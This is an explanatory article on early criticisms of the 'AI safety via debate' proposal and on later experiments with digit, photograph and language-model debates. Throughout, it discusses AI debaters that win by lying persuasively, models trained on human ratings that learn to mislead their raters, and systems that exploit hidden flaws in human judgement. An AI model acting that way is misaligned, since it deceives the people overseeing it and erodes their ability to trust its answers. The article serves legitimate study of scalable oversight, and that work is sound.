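# Early Criticisms of AI Safety via Debate, 2018 to 2020

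## What did the 2018 proposal claim, and what had to be true for it to work?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training artificial intelligence systems to answer honestly when people cannot check the answers. Two AI systems argue over a question, a human judge picks the winner, and the winner receives a reward. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It belongs to AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want. Criticism began within days of publication, and much of it came from the proposers. Most of it concerns a particular rule of the game or an assumption behind it.

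### Answers that nobody can check

Developers often train an AI system by having people reward the behaviour they like. A person can show a system how to label a photograph. Showing a robot how to do a backflip is much harder, but a person who cannot do that can still tell a good backflip from a bad one and reward the robot accordingly. Irving and colleagues were concerned with harder tasks, where a person can neither produce a good answer nor tell whether a given answer is good, because it is too hard to follow or contains a flaw too subtle to notice. The announcement that went with the paper, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the example of an AI system that coordinates a large set of industrial robots.

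Rewards given in that condition go to whatever looks good. In *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's later experiments with human debaters, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying him by how good his answers look to a layperson. This encourages lazy and incorrect answers, and so would rewarding an AI system the same way if it knew more physics than any human.

A second AI system could point out flaws in the answer. But the criticism may itself be wrong or dishonest, and the person may be no better at checking it than at checking the answer. So the criticism also needs a critic, whose objections need checking in turn. Irving and colleagues proposed letting two systems keep objecting to each other until the remaining dispute is small enough for a person to decide.

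### The rules

The simplest version of the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge looks over the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. The reward is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss, so each tries only to raise its own chance of winning.

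The judge also needs instructions, for which the paper's sample wording is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Irving and colleagues add that a debater need only find a flaw in one of its opponent's arguments, however many the opponent has made. In competitive debates between people, by contrast, a debater loses points for leaving an argument unanswered. When the question concerns something too large for the judge to examine in full, such as an enormous image or a long document, the debaters may reveal small pieces of it, and the scheme then depends on those pieces being genuine.

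Each debater picks its own answer, so neither has to argue for a falsehood. If honesty is the winning strategy, the two will often pick the same answer, and it is not obvious what they would then argue about. Wei Dai raised this in the comments on *AI Safety via Debate*, the post that announced the paper on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write. Irving replied that once both debaters have given the same true answer, the rest of the game doesn't matter. He thought it did matter how debaters behave close to that point, and whether they might be drawn to agree on a slightly wrong answer.

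Debate is a training method, so the system doesn't need to debate once training is over. It can stop at step 2 and give its answer. A user who accepts that answer sees no transcript and is relying on the thousands of games played during training. People would not have to judge all of those games, because developers could train another model to predict human verdicts and use it to judge most of them.

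### Alaska or Bali

The paper's example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns because it believes nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. It doesn't end when the judge feels certain, because a judge could have felt certain of Bali before hearing about the passport, and of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

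Neither debater lists everything relevant to the choice, such as the quality of the beaches or how warm Alaska gets in summer. All the possible points and replies form a tree, and a debate follows one path through it. That path can stand in for the whole tree only because each debater chooses the strongest move it can find. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a professional's opening move but can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals. Beth Barnes, who worked on OpenAI's experiments with human debaters, told Filan (2021), the host of an AI safety podcast, that a win is evidence for an answer only if the losing side brought up all the relevant criticisms.

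A debater who changes its answer loses. If Alice answers "Alaska", Bob replies "Bali", and Alice then says that on reflection she prefers Hawaii, Bob should win, because Alice has conceded that Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. In a LessWrong post, *Thoughts on AI safety via debate*, Gordon Worley called this a critical deficiency, because Hawaii may be the best of the three answers and the rules forbid Alice from switching to it. That is a fair complaint about a single debate. Over many debates, though, the penalty gives a debater that keeps losing with Alaska a reason to open with Hawaii, and the opening answer is what users will eventually see. Worley allowed that debate might serve inside a larger process that lets the debaters change, and training is such a process.

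Wei Dai pointed out another weakness in the example. A strong Alice would foresee the reply about expedited service and never bring up the passport. Irving agreed that the example was too simple and said he too was dissatisfied with the existing picture of what nearly optimal debates look like.

### The central claim and what depends on it

Irving and colleagues rest the proposal on one claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They present it as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. A liar must find a falsehood that survives attack, while the opponent must find one attack that the judge accepts. Because the claim compares the difficulty of these two tasks, it could hold even if lies were easy to invent, provided that exposing them was easier.

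If it does hold, honest play should be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing only its own strategy. A simplified version of the vacation debate shows why. Suppose Alice names a destination, Bob either agrees or names another, and the judge can correctly rank any two. If Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob can name a better one and win. So Alice has to start with the best, and Bob can do no better than agree. The judge ends up with the best destination overall after comparing at most two. Irving and colleagues hope that in full debates, too, every equilibrium has both debaters trying to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

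An equilibrium helps only if training reaches it. The paper proposes self-play, which trains a system by having it compete against copies of itself. A later survey, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), describes a model called Alice learning to win debates against a copy of itself called Bob. Self-play had recently produced superhuman players of Go and chess, and it supplies opponents of the right strength throughout training, since a beginner only has to beat another beginner. But Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explains why self-play should settle on the best strategy, even in board games. They also worried that debaters who had become honest might forget how to rebut lies, and then lose to the first debater that started lying again.

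The central claim is partly about people, because a debater has to refute a lie to the satisfaction of a particular human judge. The paper's theoretical support comes from an analogy with complexity theory. If the debaters are perfect and the judge has limited time but makes no errors, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question. Irving and colleagues infer that above some threshold of ability, the judge no longer limits what debate can achieve, but they leave open whether humans are above that threshold. The paper's only evidence from actual play was a small test with handwritten digits and some informal games about photographs of cats and dogs.

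The last assumption is that debate can compete with less safe training methods. Irving and colleagues want debaters at equilibrium to be about as capable as AI systems trained with no safety measures, because developers are less likely to adopt a safe method that produces weaker systems. Debate doesn't restrict how a system works inside, but OpenAI conceded that training systems to debate takes more computation than training them to answer directly, so less safe methods that need less computation might win out.

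Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restates much of this chain of assumptions for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The argument requires that the system has become good at the debate game and that good play implies the system is mostly honest. These two claims cover the 2018 assumptions about training, equilibrium and judges. Buhl adds two claims about what happens after training: the system does not become significantly less honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. *AI safety via debate* left those issues to other methods. It says that debate was not designed to keep a system reliable in situations unlike its training. Barnes made the same point to Filan with the example of a robot that walks off a cliff because it doesn't know what cliffs are.

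### Amplification, the proposal that debate came from

Irving and colleagues report that they found debate while trying to understand amplification, an earlier idea of Christiano's. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the procedure. A person receives a question that is too hard for her and splits it into subquestions. Barnes suggested to Filan that the subquestions for the vacation question might be which climates the traveller likes, how much flights cost and whether the passport is ready. Copies of the current AI system answer the subquestions, and the person combines their answers into an answer to the original question. The developers then train the system to produce that combined answer on its own. The process repeats, with the improved system able to answer harder subquestions in each round. At first the system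 answers at random, so the person can only answer questions she could have answered without it, and the system starts by learning to copy those answers.

If all goes well, the system eventually approximates the work of an enormous team of copies of that person. Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five small algorithmic tasks, using a hand-written program instead of a person to split up the questions. The procedure worked on those tasks, but the tests didn't show whether people can split up real questions this way.

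Amplification and debate differ in who answers the subquestions. In amplification, each one goes to an independent copy of the system. In debate, the answers come from debaters defending an answer to the main question, which makes the process more adversarial. Under amplification, the person has the difficult job of thinking of the subquestion that would expose a hidden error. In debate, she can leave this to the opponent, who has a reason to look for the error and steer the argument towards it. Christiano, in the LessWrong thread, considered this debate's main advantage. Wei Dai thought the two approaches were about equally difficult and that their difficulties were highly correlated. If he was right, many of the objections to debate also apply to amplification.

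### The first critics

The proposers were their own first critics. The fifth section of the paper, headed "Reasons to worry", sets out ten of them:

1. People may believe whatever they want to hear.
2. Judges may not understand the debates.
3. Honesty may not be the best policy.
4. Systems trained for debate may lose performance.
5. Play that is close to equilibrium, but not at it, may not be honest.
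6. Equilibria may not be stable during training.
7. Debates may fail to converge on a verdict.
8. The judge and the computer code may have security vulnerabilities.
9. The method may fail for simulations that involve chance.
10. Training a superhuman AI system to be convincing sounds dangerous.

The paper and its announcement came out on 3 May 2018. On 9 May, Barnes (2018) presented the idea in a Cambridge seminar titled *AI Safety via Debate*. By 10 May, Worley and Vaniver, both LessWrong users, had each posted a commentary, and Wei Dai was questioning Irving and Christiano under the announcement. The paper on amplification followed in October.

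*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, published in the online journal Distill in February 2019, argues that only experiments on people can resolve the uncertainties about human reasoning and bias. That November, Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, a mathematical study of the debate game. A team at OpenAI that included Barnes, Christiano and Irving spent the second half of the year running debates between people on physics problems, revising the rules whenever the dishonest side found a way to win. They published their write-up in 2020 on the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for technical work.

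A further critique, "The 'AI Debate' Debate", appeared on LessWrong on 2 July 2020. In *Debate update*, published that December, Barnes and Christiano described the problem they had run into in their experiments, which was that neither debater could find the flaw in some long arguments for false conclusions. "Debate Minus Factored Cognition", posted on LessWrong on 29 December, examined how much of the proposal would still work without the assumption that people can break hard questions into easy ones.

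## Did the first small experiments show that honesty wins?

If an honest player can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system that learns to play well should end up honest. Irving and colleagues tested the central claim, that honesty wins, on handwritten digits and photographs of cats and dogs. In both tests, one side had to defend the truth and the other a falsehood, whereas in the full proposal the players choose their own answers.

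Ideally the debaters would reason better than the judge. Few AI systems in 2018 could out-reason a person at anything, so Irving and colleagues instead gave the debaters more information by letting only them see the picture.

### Arguing over a handwritten digit

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of small images drawn in white ink on black. The judge was a neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained in advance to name a digit from a few inked pixels picked at random. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% of the time with four. They didn't train the judge further alongside the debaters, since that would have meant telling it the right answers, and debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody has.

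Each debater names a digit, and the two take turns revealing one inked pixel at a time. They can't fake a pixel, though a liar can pick misleading ones. After four or six pixels, the judge picks the digit that looks more likely, and the debater who named it wins. In the example from Irving and colleagues' announcement, the image shows a 5 and Alice claims it is a 6. She reveals pixels along the bottom curve. Bob answers with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink.

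These debaters were untrained and chose each move using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations of a game and favours the moves that turn out well. The search ran 10,000 trials per move and could consult the judge throughout, so the results approximate what extremely strong debaters would do against this particular judge. They don't show that self-play would produce such debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested that much later, with language models.

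Irving and colleagues ran the game with and without a rule that the liar must commit to one false digit at the start. The honest player won this often:

| Pixels shown | First to move | Liar need not commit | Liar must commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
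| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Without the rule binding the liar to a first answer, the liar won if the judge settled on any of the nine wrong digits. The honest player had to rule out all nine with two or three pixels, while the liar could start by hinting at a 3 and finish by hinting at an 8. A liar who has to say "8" at the start can't switch, so the honest player can use every pixel to show that the digit isn't an 8. With four pixels and the honest player moving first, an uncommitted liar reduced the judge's accuracy to 51.0%, hardly better than with random pixels. Much of the honest player's success therefore depended on the binding first answer, which Worley disliked in the vacation example.

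The scoring still favored the committed liar, because Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any one succeeded. They averaged three runs per lie to reduce noise in the search. Without that step, the honest player's averages drop slightly, to 83.8% with four pixels and 87.7% with six.

Most of the successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Liars could especially easily pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, whereas the judge's mistakes on random pixels had no obvious pattern. Irving and colleagues blamed the rule that debaters could reveal only inked pixels. The simplest proof that a digit isn't an 8 is a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, and the honest player couldn't reveal one. So a liar can win even when a simple refutation exists, if the rules don't let the honest player present it.

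When the judge saw six pixels and the liar had to commit to its false answer in advance, the liar won on 11.1% of the images. If debaters could choose their answers, training against this judge would reward them for lying on those images.

### How much of the gain came from debate?

The 2018 paper compared debate only with random pixels. That is a weak comparison, because an honest expert picks half the evidence in a debate. It would be more informative to compare debate with what later researchers call consultancy, where a single adviser picks all the evidence the judge sees and has no opponent.

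A later rerun, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, compares debate with an unopposed adviser. It divides each image into 36 cells and reveals four of them. The adviser, or the first debater, names the digit it can most easily convince the judge of, and the score is how often that digit is correct. On MNIST, with a judge trained only on random cells, the adviser was right 90.4% of the time and the debater about 95.3%. The same judge was right 60.6% of the time when shown one random set of four cells.

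So debate beat consultancy, but the rerun also averaged the judge's opinion over every possible set of four cells, with no adviser, and that scored 93.5%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, averaging scored 49.1%, debate 47.8% and the adviser 40.9%. The explanation in *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* is that an unopposed adviser searches for the rare combinations of cells that happen to fool the judge, and an opponent makes those combinations hard to reach. When the judge was instead trained on the games it was judging, and could see which digit the adviser had named, the adviser and the best version of debate both scored about 94% on MNIST.

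This makes the jump from 59.4% to 88.9% much weaker evidence than it seemed. The argument is weaker against debate in general, because averaging over random glimpses works for pictures but would fail for many other things. For example, a few random lines from a book will rarely answer a question about it.

### Cat or dog

For the second test, OpenAI built a website for a three-player game. Two players, the debaters, see a photograph of a cat or a dog. The third, the judge, sees a blank background on which the debaters draw rectangles to show where things are. The debaters can say anything, and each may reveal one pixel of the photograph, which is always genuine. Irving and colleagues recommended assigning the sides at random, because two people choosing their own sides might both choose to be honest.

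Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice, who is honest, draws a thin rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't agree, so he says the photograph shows a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit everything around it, and the argument narrows until the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals.

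The one-pixel limit is less restrictive than it seems, because Alice can describe as many pixels as she likes, and if she lies about one, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't reveal a pixel, he is in effect admitting that her descriptions are true.

Irving and colleagues wrote that for people who know the game "it is extremely difficult to lie", and that the honest side usually won. They had only played informally and gave no win rates. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask questions, to be fair to the liar, who had the hard mental work of inventing a detailed and consistent picture.

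That difficulty makes the result hard to interpret. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes how a judge can ruin the game by asking each player to spend fifteen seconds naming as many details as possible. The honest player reads them off the photograph, while the liar stumbles. An AI system might not, because it could generate a complete false picture before the game and describe it as fluently as the real one. The central claim is about whether lies can survive refutation, and a human liar's failure to think fast enough is little evidence about that.

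In his LessWrong commentary, Vaniver noticed the same advantage when everyone talked quickly. He suggested letting the liar work from a doctored version of the photograph or the most similar real photograph of the other animal.

### What a pixel could not settle

Vaniver had played several games, and his account is more useful than the win rate because he describes the moves. In one game, he honestly argued that the photograph showed a tortoiseshell cat, pointing out the patches of colour and saying that dogs never have that colouring. A judge who knew nothing about coats would have had to take his word for it, and he could have made up a similar rule just as confidently. The opponent's pixel couldn't expose a made-up rule about cats, because it can only disprove statements about the photograph.

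Some features of the photograph itself were nearly as hard to check. Whiskers are good evidence of a cat, but no single pixel shows whether there are any, because a pale pixel could just as well be fur or a reflection. Vaniver found only the shape of the pupil reliably useful. If one player draws a tall, narrow box around the pupil and the other draws a square one, it is easy to find a pixel that must be part of the pupil if one player is right but not if the other is.

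A liar can also tell only lies too small to be worth exposing. If Bob calls a light grey pixel medium grey, Alice gains little by revealing it. The judge may not be able to tell the two shades apart, and Alice will have no reveal left if Bob later calls a white pixel black. Vaniver's extreme example was an image altered very slightly everywhere so that a classifier mistakes it for something else. A liar who described the altered image would be almost right about every pixel.

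Wei Dai suggested in the comments that AI debaters could avoid this problem by stating colours as exact numbers. He argued that they have no good reason to talk about subjective impressions, so a judge could rule against a debater who did. An honest debater could then list a series of values. Even if the list didn't prove that the other side was lying, a somewhat better chance of winning would push both debaters towards honesty during training.

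Vaniver replied that the honest side would be certain to win if there were no limit on how much the players could say. Both players could dictate a complete image, and each could then check one pixel of the other's. But in the situations debate is for, the judge has little time or couldn't make sense of the raw numbers. A debater therefore has a legitimate reason to summarise, and a summary is easier to slant than a number. Wei Dai's answer addresses shades of grey in a small photograph, but it is less useful for a subject that takes a long list of facts to describe.

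### Disputes over facts and disputes over inferences

One of Vaniver's examples was a photograph of a black cat. An honest player can point to the nose, but a liar can say that the animal is a chocolate Labrador and that its nose is lower down, on what is really the cat's chest. Both places are dark, so revealing a pixel doesn't settle which one is the nose, even when the players agree on the colour of every pixel.

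A fact can decide a debate only if the debaters disagree about the fact but agree about what would follow from it. The digit game guaranteed agreement about what followed, because the judge was a trained classifier that drew the inferences itself. Vaniver doubted that the same would hold outside images. He gave the example of a drug that clears out ageing cells. One debater says that clearing them will lengthen life, and the other says that it will shorten life because so many cells die at once. Both may accept the same laboratory measurements, so a judge might have to know as much about the biology as they do to decide between them.

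Wei Dai agreed that the judge needs enough expertise to assess a disputed inference. He said the honest debater could sometimes supply it, for instance by pointing to the relevant passage in a textbook, but he didn't know the solution where that was impossible. He noted that the paper itself raised the problem. Irving and colleagues had written that a judge can check reasoning with unfamiliar concepts when it follows a mechanical procedure, but that people constantly reason with concepts they can't formalise in this way.

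Both experiments are limited as evidence that honesty wins, mainly because their judges lacked only information. In such a game, many lies will contradict something the judge can look at, which makes them easy to refute. Refuting a lie is harder when the judge has all the information but can't follow the reasoning.

Vaniver was also concerned about honest disagreement. One group played with a drawing that might have been a cat or a dog. One player thought it was a cat and the other thought it was a dog, and since both believed they had the liar's role, each argued against their own view. They didn't disagree about any pixel, but the ears looked like a cat's and the fur looked more like a dog's. Wei Dai thought debaters in such cases were supposed to give probabilities and argue for those, but he complained that the paper didn't explain this well enough for him to picture such a debate.

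Even so, playing the game left Vaniver more optimistic about debate than reading a draft of the paper had. He expected debate to play a small part in alignment, and he worried that it succeeded on toy examples only because they were toys, since people would most need it when facing real uncertainty. Shah (2018) highlighted the commentary in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*. Shah, who had not played, said he had at first found it unintuitive how a debate picks out one path through a tree of arguments, and that concrete examples like Vaniver's would have helped.

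### A harder test

OpenAI also tried a few informal debates between experts on questions in theoretical computer science, with a lay judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* reports that in the first debate the judge picked the liar. The debaters could point to short definitions on Wikipedia, but not to a page that answered the question. They wrote out the debate with very little interaction so that hesitation or tone wouldn't give away the liar, and they planned to show the transcript to other judges. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater, who couldn't tell what the judge was thinking, never corrected this easy mistake.

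In the second debate a judge could ask questions throughout, and a separate group then judged from the finished transcript. The judge's questions had made the cat-or-dog game too easy for the honest side, but here the honest side had lost because the judge couldn't ask any. An experiment on people has to let the honest debater find out what the judge has misunderstood without giving the judge a way to catch the liar that wouldn't work on a machine.

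## Does the more persuasive debater tend to be the one telling the truth?

The judge picks the winner and can only go by what seems true, so a false argument that convinces the judge earns the same reward as a true one. Over thousands of training games, debaters will increasingly make whatever arguments convince the judge, and the rules of the game don't ensure that those arguments are true.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* proposes grading a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. In these terms, the objection is that for some questions the most persuasive answer is wrong, and a well-trained debater will find it.

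### Training systems to be convincing

Irving and colleagues admitted that training an AI system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest, but this seemed to make the problem worse. Nobody has a separate test of honesty, and debate would be unnecessary if someone did. Without one, the two debaters could collect the reward by telling lies that agreed with each other, and neither would have a reason to expose the other.

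They also replied that the danger isn't unique to debate, because AI systems trained in ordinary ways had already learned to game the measures used to reward them. That has held up. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from October 2024, the computer scientist Julian Michael said it was well documented that training on human ratings can encourage models to mislead their raters. So the main question is whether debate rewards less deception than ordinary training does.

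Irving and colleagues' main answer was that the 2018 game forces no one to lie. A lawyer has to argue for the client, and a school debating team has to argue for whichever side it draws, but debaters in the game choose their own answers. The researchers hoped that debaters would then convince the judge by raising subtle points the other side had missed, and not by "misleading salesmanship". To encourage this, the judge could be told to punish any statement that the opponent shows to be misleading, even if the verdict then leaves the original question unanswered.

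A debater that is free to tell the truth will still lie whenever lying wins more often, so the answer depends on how reliably the judge punishes lies. Gordon Worley made this objection in a May 2018 commentary. He saw no compelling argument that a judge could punish lies reliably, and he expected AI debaters to have the same incentives to lie that people have when they debate. He noted that Irving and colleagues had themselves expressed only hope on this point.

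The punishment works only if the opponent notices the misleading statement and the judge believes the opponent. A judge who can't tell a lie from the truth may also be unable to tell a fair accusation from an unfair one. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. Under the rules Bob should lose, but the judge may be tempted to keep believing the convincing point.

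Worley openly favoured an alternative of his own, in which a single system argues for a thesis, then against it, then looks for a better-supported position combining the two. This would remove the incentive to beat an opponent, but it would also remove the opponent's incentive to find mistakes. In 2018 neither Worley nor debate's proposers had much evidence about whether judges punish lies. The only tests were the digit and photograph games, in which a debater could expose many lies by revealing a pixel.

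### How much persuasion can human judgement withstand?

In *Why I'm excited about Debate* (January 2021), the alignment researcher Richard Ngo wrote that he had once thought debate impractical because debates between people are a poor way of reaching the truth. He now thought the comparison was misleading.

Ngo's argument builds on the 2018 paper's comparison with Go. One line of argument can stand in for all the others, as a single game does in Go, if losing that line means losing the whole debate. That rule would be too harsh for people, who often make small mistakes, and human audiences rarely punish minor errors. Ngo suggested imagining a debate in which each side can consult a large team of experts before every argument. A small falsehood in such a debate is probably deliberate, so the judge can reasonably treat it as decisive. An honest debater would sometimes lose through an unlucky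 slip, but developers can run many debates to average out the luck.

This explains why a strict rule makes more sense for AI systems than for people. It doesn't show that the judge will recognise the falsehood when the opponent points it out, which Worley doubted.

Ngo also drew on Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier's theory that human reasoning evolved mainly to justify ourselves to others, persuade them and weigh what they say. If so, people reason badly partly because evolution favoured failings such as overconfidence in one's own claims, yet they have still managed to do science. Ngo concluded that debate could lead to the truth fairly well even if the incentives in training weren't quite right. He added that preventing a disaster only requires debate to be accurate enough to detect one, which should be much easier than getting every subtle question right.

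Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, disputed the evolutionary claim in a comment. He argued that nobody gains by producing a better kind of argument until listeners can recognise it as better, so the ability to recognise good arguments must have come first and must have been useful for something else. He wrote that if arguments served only to win people over, the persuasive ones would be no use for building a spaceship. Ngo agreed and clarified that he had meant a contest in which speakers try to convince and listeners try to tell more correct arguments from less correct ones. That contest depends on the listeners' judgement, and Yudkowsky's next comment was about how that judgement might fail.

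Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that produces English sentences, each of which a person rates from 1 to 100 for how good and useful it seems. He assumed for the sake of argument that the system optimizes only for a high rating on its next sentence and never tries to seize control of the ratings, but he still expected it to fail. People evolved among others who were trying to persuade them, so their judgement can probably withstand about as much persuasion as humans are capable of. A system whose sentences score higher than any person's is searching harder for a high rating than people do. If it searches hard enough, he argued, it will find sentences that score well because they exploit a flaw in human judgement, possibly one nobody knows about.

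He illustrated this with simple statistics. Let V be the real value of a sentence and D the error in its rating, so that the rating is U = V + D. Suppose V and D are independent and each follows a bell curve centred on zero. On average, the share of a rating that reflects real value is then the variance of V divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, a sentence rated 3 has an expected value of 1.5. If D has ten times the variance of V, a sentence rated 11 has an expected value of 1.

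The sentence people rate highest is still better than average if they judge every kind of sentence about equally reliably. But when they judge some kinds much less reliably than others, searching for the highest ratings leads towards the kinds they judge worst. Yudkowsky gives the example of early web search, where pages that repeated the word "omelet" were usually about omelets until spammers began repeating it on pages that sold other things.

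Ngo replied that he thought he agreed with all of this, and saw it as one reason debate could be valuable. He hoped debate would let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments than they otherwise could. It would fail at some point, but perhaps only after it had helped researchers find a better solution. He said he had no strong intuition about whether that hope was justified.

Yudkowsky's argument might not carry over to debate, mainly because his sentence-rating system has no opponent. In a debate, the opponent searches just as hard and has a reason to tell the judge when an argument is appealing because of a mistake. This helps with mistakes the opponent can explain, such as a misquoted source. It helps less if the judge trusts a certain style of argument, and the opponent can use the same weakness to make a false objection sound right.

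Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, thought the comparison with Go failed here. The rules of Go determine the winner whatever the players do, and no stone can change the board so that the other player can no longer win. In debate the judge decides the score, and an argument might change the judge so that the other debater can no longer win. If people have weaknesses, he wrote, debaters searching for winning arguments will try to find them.

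### What difference does an opponent make?

Testing any of this requires comparing persuasion with an opponent to persuasion without one. Researchers use a setup called consultancy for the version without an opponent, which the 2018 digit test did not include. A consultant argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. The experimenters assign the consultant the right answer in half the cases and the wrong answer in the other half, without telling the judge which. This is meant to represent a bad case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which the raters can't tell good answers from bad ones.

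A more persuasive consultant can easily make the judge less accurate. Suppose the consultant convinces the judge in a fraction *c* of the cases where it is right and a fraction *w* of the cases where it is wrong. The judge's accuracy is (*c* + 1 − *w*)/2. If the consultant always convinces the judge, *c* and *w* are both 1 and the judge's accuracy is 50%. In a debate between two copies of one model, both sides become more persuasive together, and the judge's accuracy depends on which side gains more.

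Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured this with language models, AI systems that read and write text. The questions were about science-fiction stories roughly 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and each came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters, unlike the judge, had read the story. They could quote from it, and a tool marked each quotation that appeared in the text. The debate lasted three rounds, with both debaters writing their arguments at the same time.

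Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive without retraining them. They had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the version most likely to persuade the judge. Like the judge, the second model hadn't read the story, so it selected for persuasiveness and couldn't check which answer was true.

When GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, served as both judge and debaters, the judge was right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy, and 48% without any help, which is about chance. A judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. Human judges also did better with debate than with a consultant.

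In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Anthony Fleming repeated part of this on a budget of about $60. Fleming used the original code and GPT-4-Turbo on 40 questions, without selecting arguments for persuasiveness. The judge was right 39 times out of 40 when the consultant argued for the right answer, but only 13 times out of 40 when it argued for the wrong one. Those two results average 65%, although Fleming's table gives 57.5%.

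| Judge's accuracy | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Fleming | 40% | 65% | 82.5% | 85% |

With only 40 questions, each of Fleming's percentages has a standard error of several points, so the differences between the two rows could easily be due to chance. But in both experiments, a misleading adviser did much less harm when the judge also heard from an opponent.

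### Did more persuasive debaters make the judge more accurate?

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters, which they made from four language models by varying how strongly they selected for persuasiveness. They rated the debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten times for every loss. They also rated each debater separately on defending right answers and wrong ones.

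The debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, the judge was right more often when the debaters were more persuasive. However, selecting consultants' arguments for persuasiveness helped the consultants more when they were wrong than when they were right, and the judge's accuracy fell.

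Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training on human ratings had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room for improvement in defending wrong ones. Human judges also made mistakes for different reasons in consultancies and debates. After a consultancy, they most often reached a wrong verdict because they hadn't got the consultant to reveal the relevant quotations. In a debate the opponent can supply those quotations, and judges most often went wrong because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

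This is the best early evidence against the objection, but the judge may have gained more from the debaters' ability than from their persuasiveness. A debater's persuasiveness depended most on which language model it was built on, and a better model probably also understands the story better and finds more useful quotations. A cleaner test is to select the most persuasive of several arguments by the same model. In a second experiment, this helped the judge little.

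Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind ran that experiment, described in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters and consultants, with judges that were equally strong or weaker. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments seemed to raise a debater's rating, but it didn't make the judge significantly more accurate. The team called this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, since choosing the best of several arguments is a rough substitute for training debaters to win. The selection worked differently here, though, because the debater model chose among its own arguments.

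The judges in both experiments also responded to things that had nothing to do with truth. In Khan and colleagues' tests, they tended to favour longer arguments, and the order of the two debaters affected the verdict. To correct for this, the experimenters limited the number of words and had each debate judged twice, with the order swapped. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, a 2024 report on both experiments, quotes Kenton as saying that who has the last word can also matter. These biases were easy to find and correct for, but Yudkowsky was worried about ones that nobody has noticed yet.

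### When the judge has the same information

Khan and colleagues' judge was at a disadvantage only because it hadn't read the story. Debaters could show it the relevant passages, and it could trust that the quotations were real. The researchers wrote that without the quotation tool, the dishonest debater could make up a different story to support its answer, and the judge would have no way to find out. The 2018 games with pixels had the same limitation. Irving made a similar point to Quanta Magazine, saying that debaters have to be better than the judge at something, and that in these tests it was knowledge.

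Kenton and colleagues therefore tried nine kinds of task, with 128 questions from each. Three were reading tasks like Khan and colleagues', where only the debaters saw the text. In five others, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge and the debaters had the same information. The ninth used college-level questions with images that everyone could see. On the last six tasks, the debaters' only advantage was that they might know more or reason better than the judge.

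Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all nine tasks. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that consultancy is easy to beat when half the consultants argue for the wrong answer. Comparing debate with a judge who just answers the question is more informative.

On the reading tasks, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, a small model that did no better than it did alone. All the judges did better still when they could read the text for themselves. On the five text-only tasks where everyone had the same information, the results were mixed:

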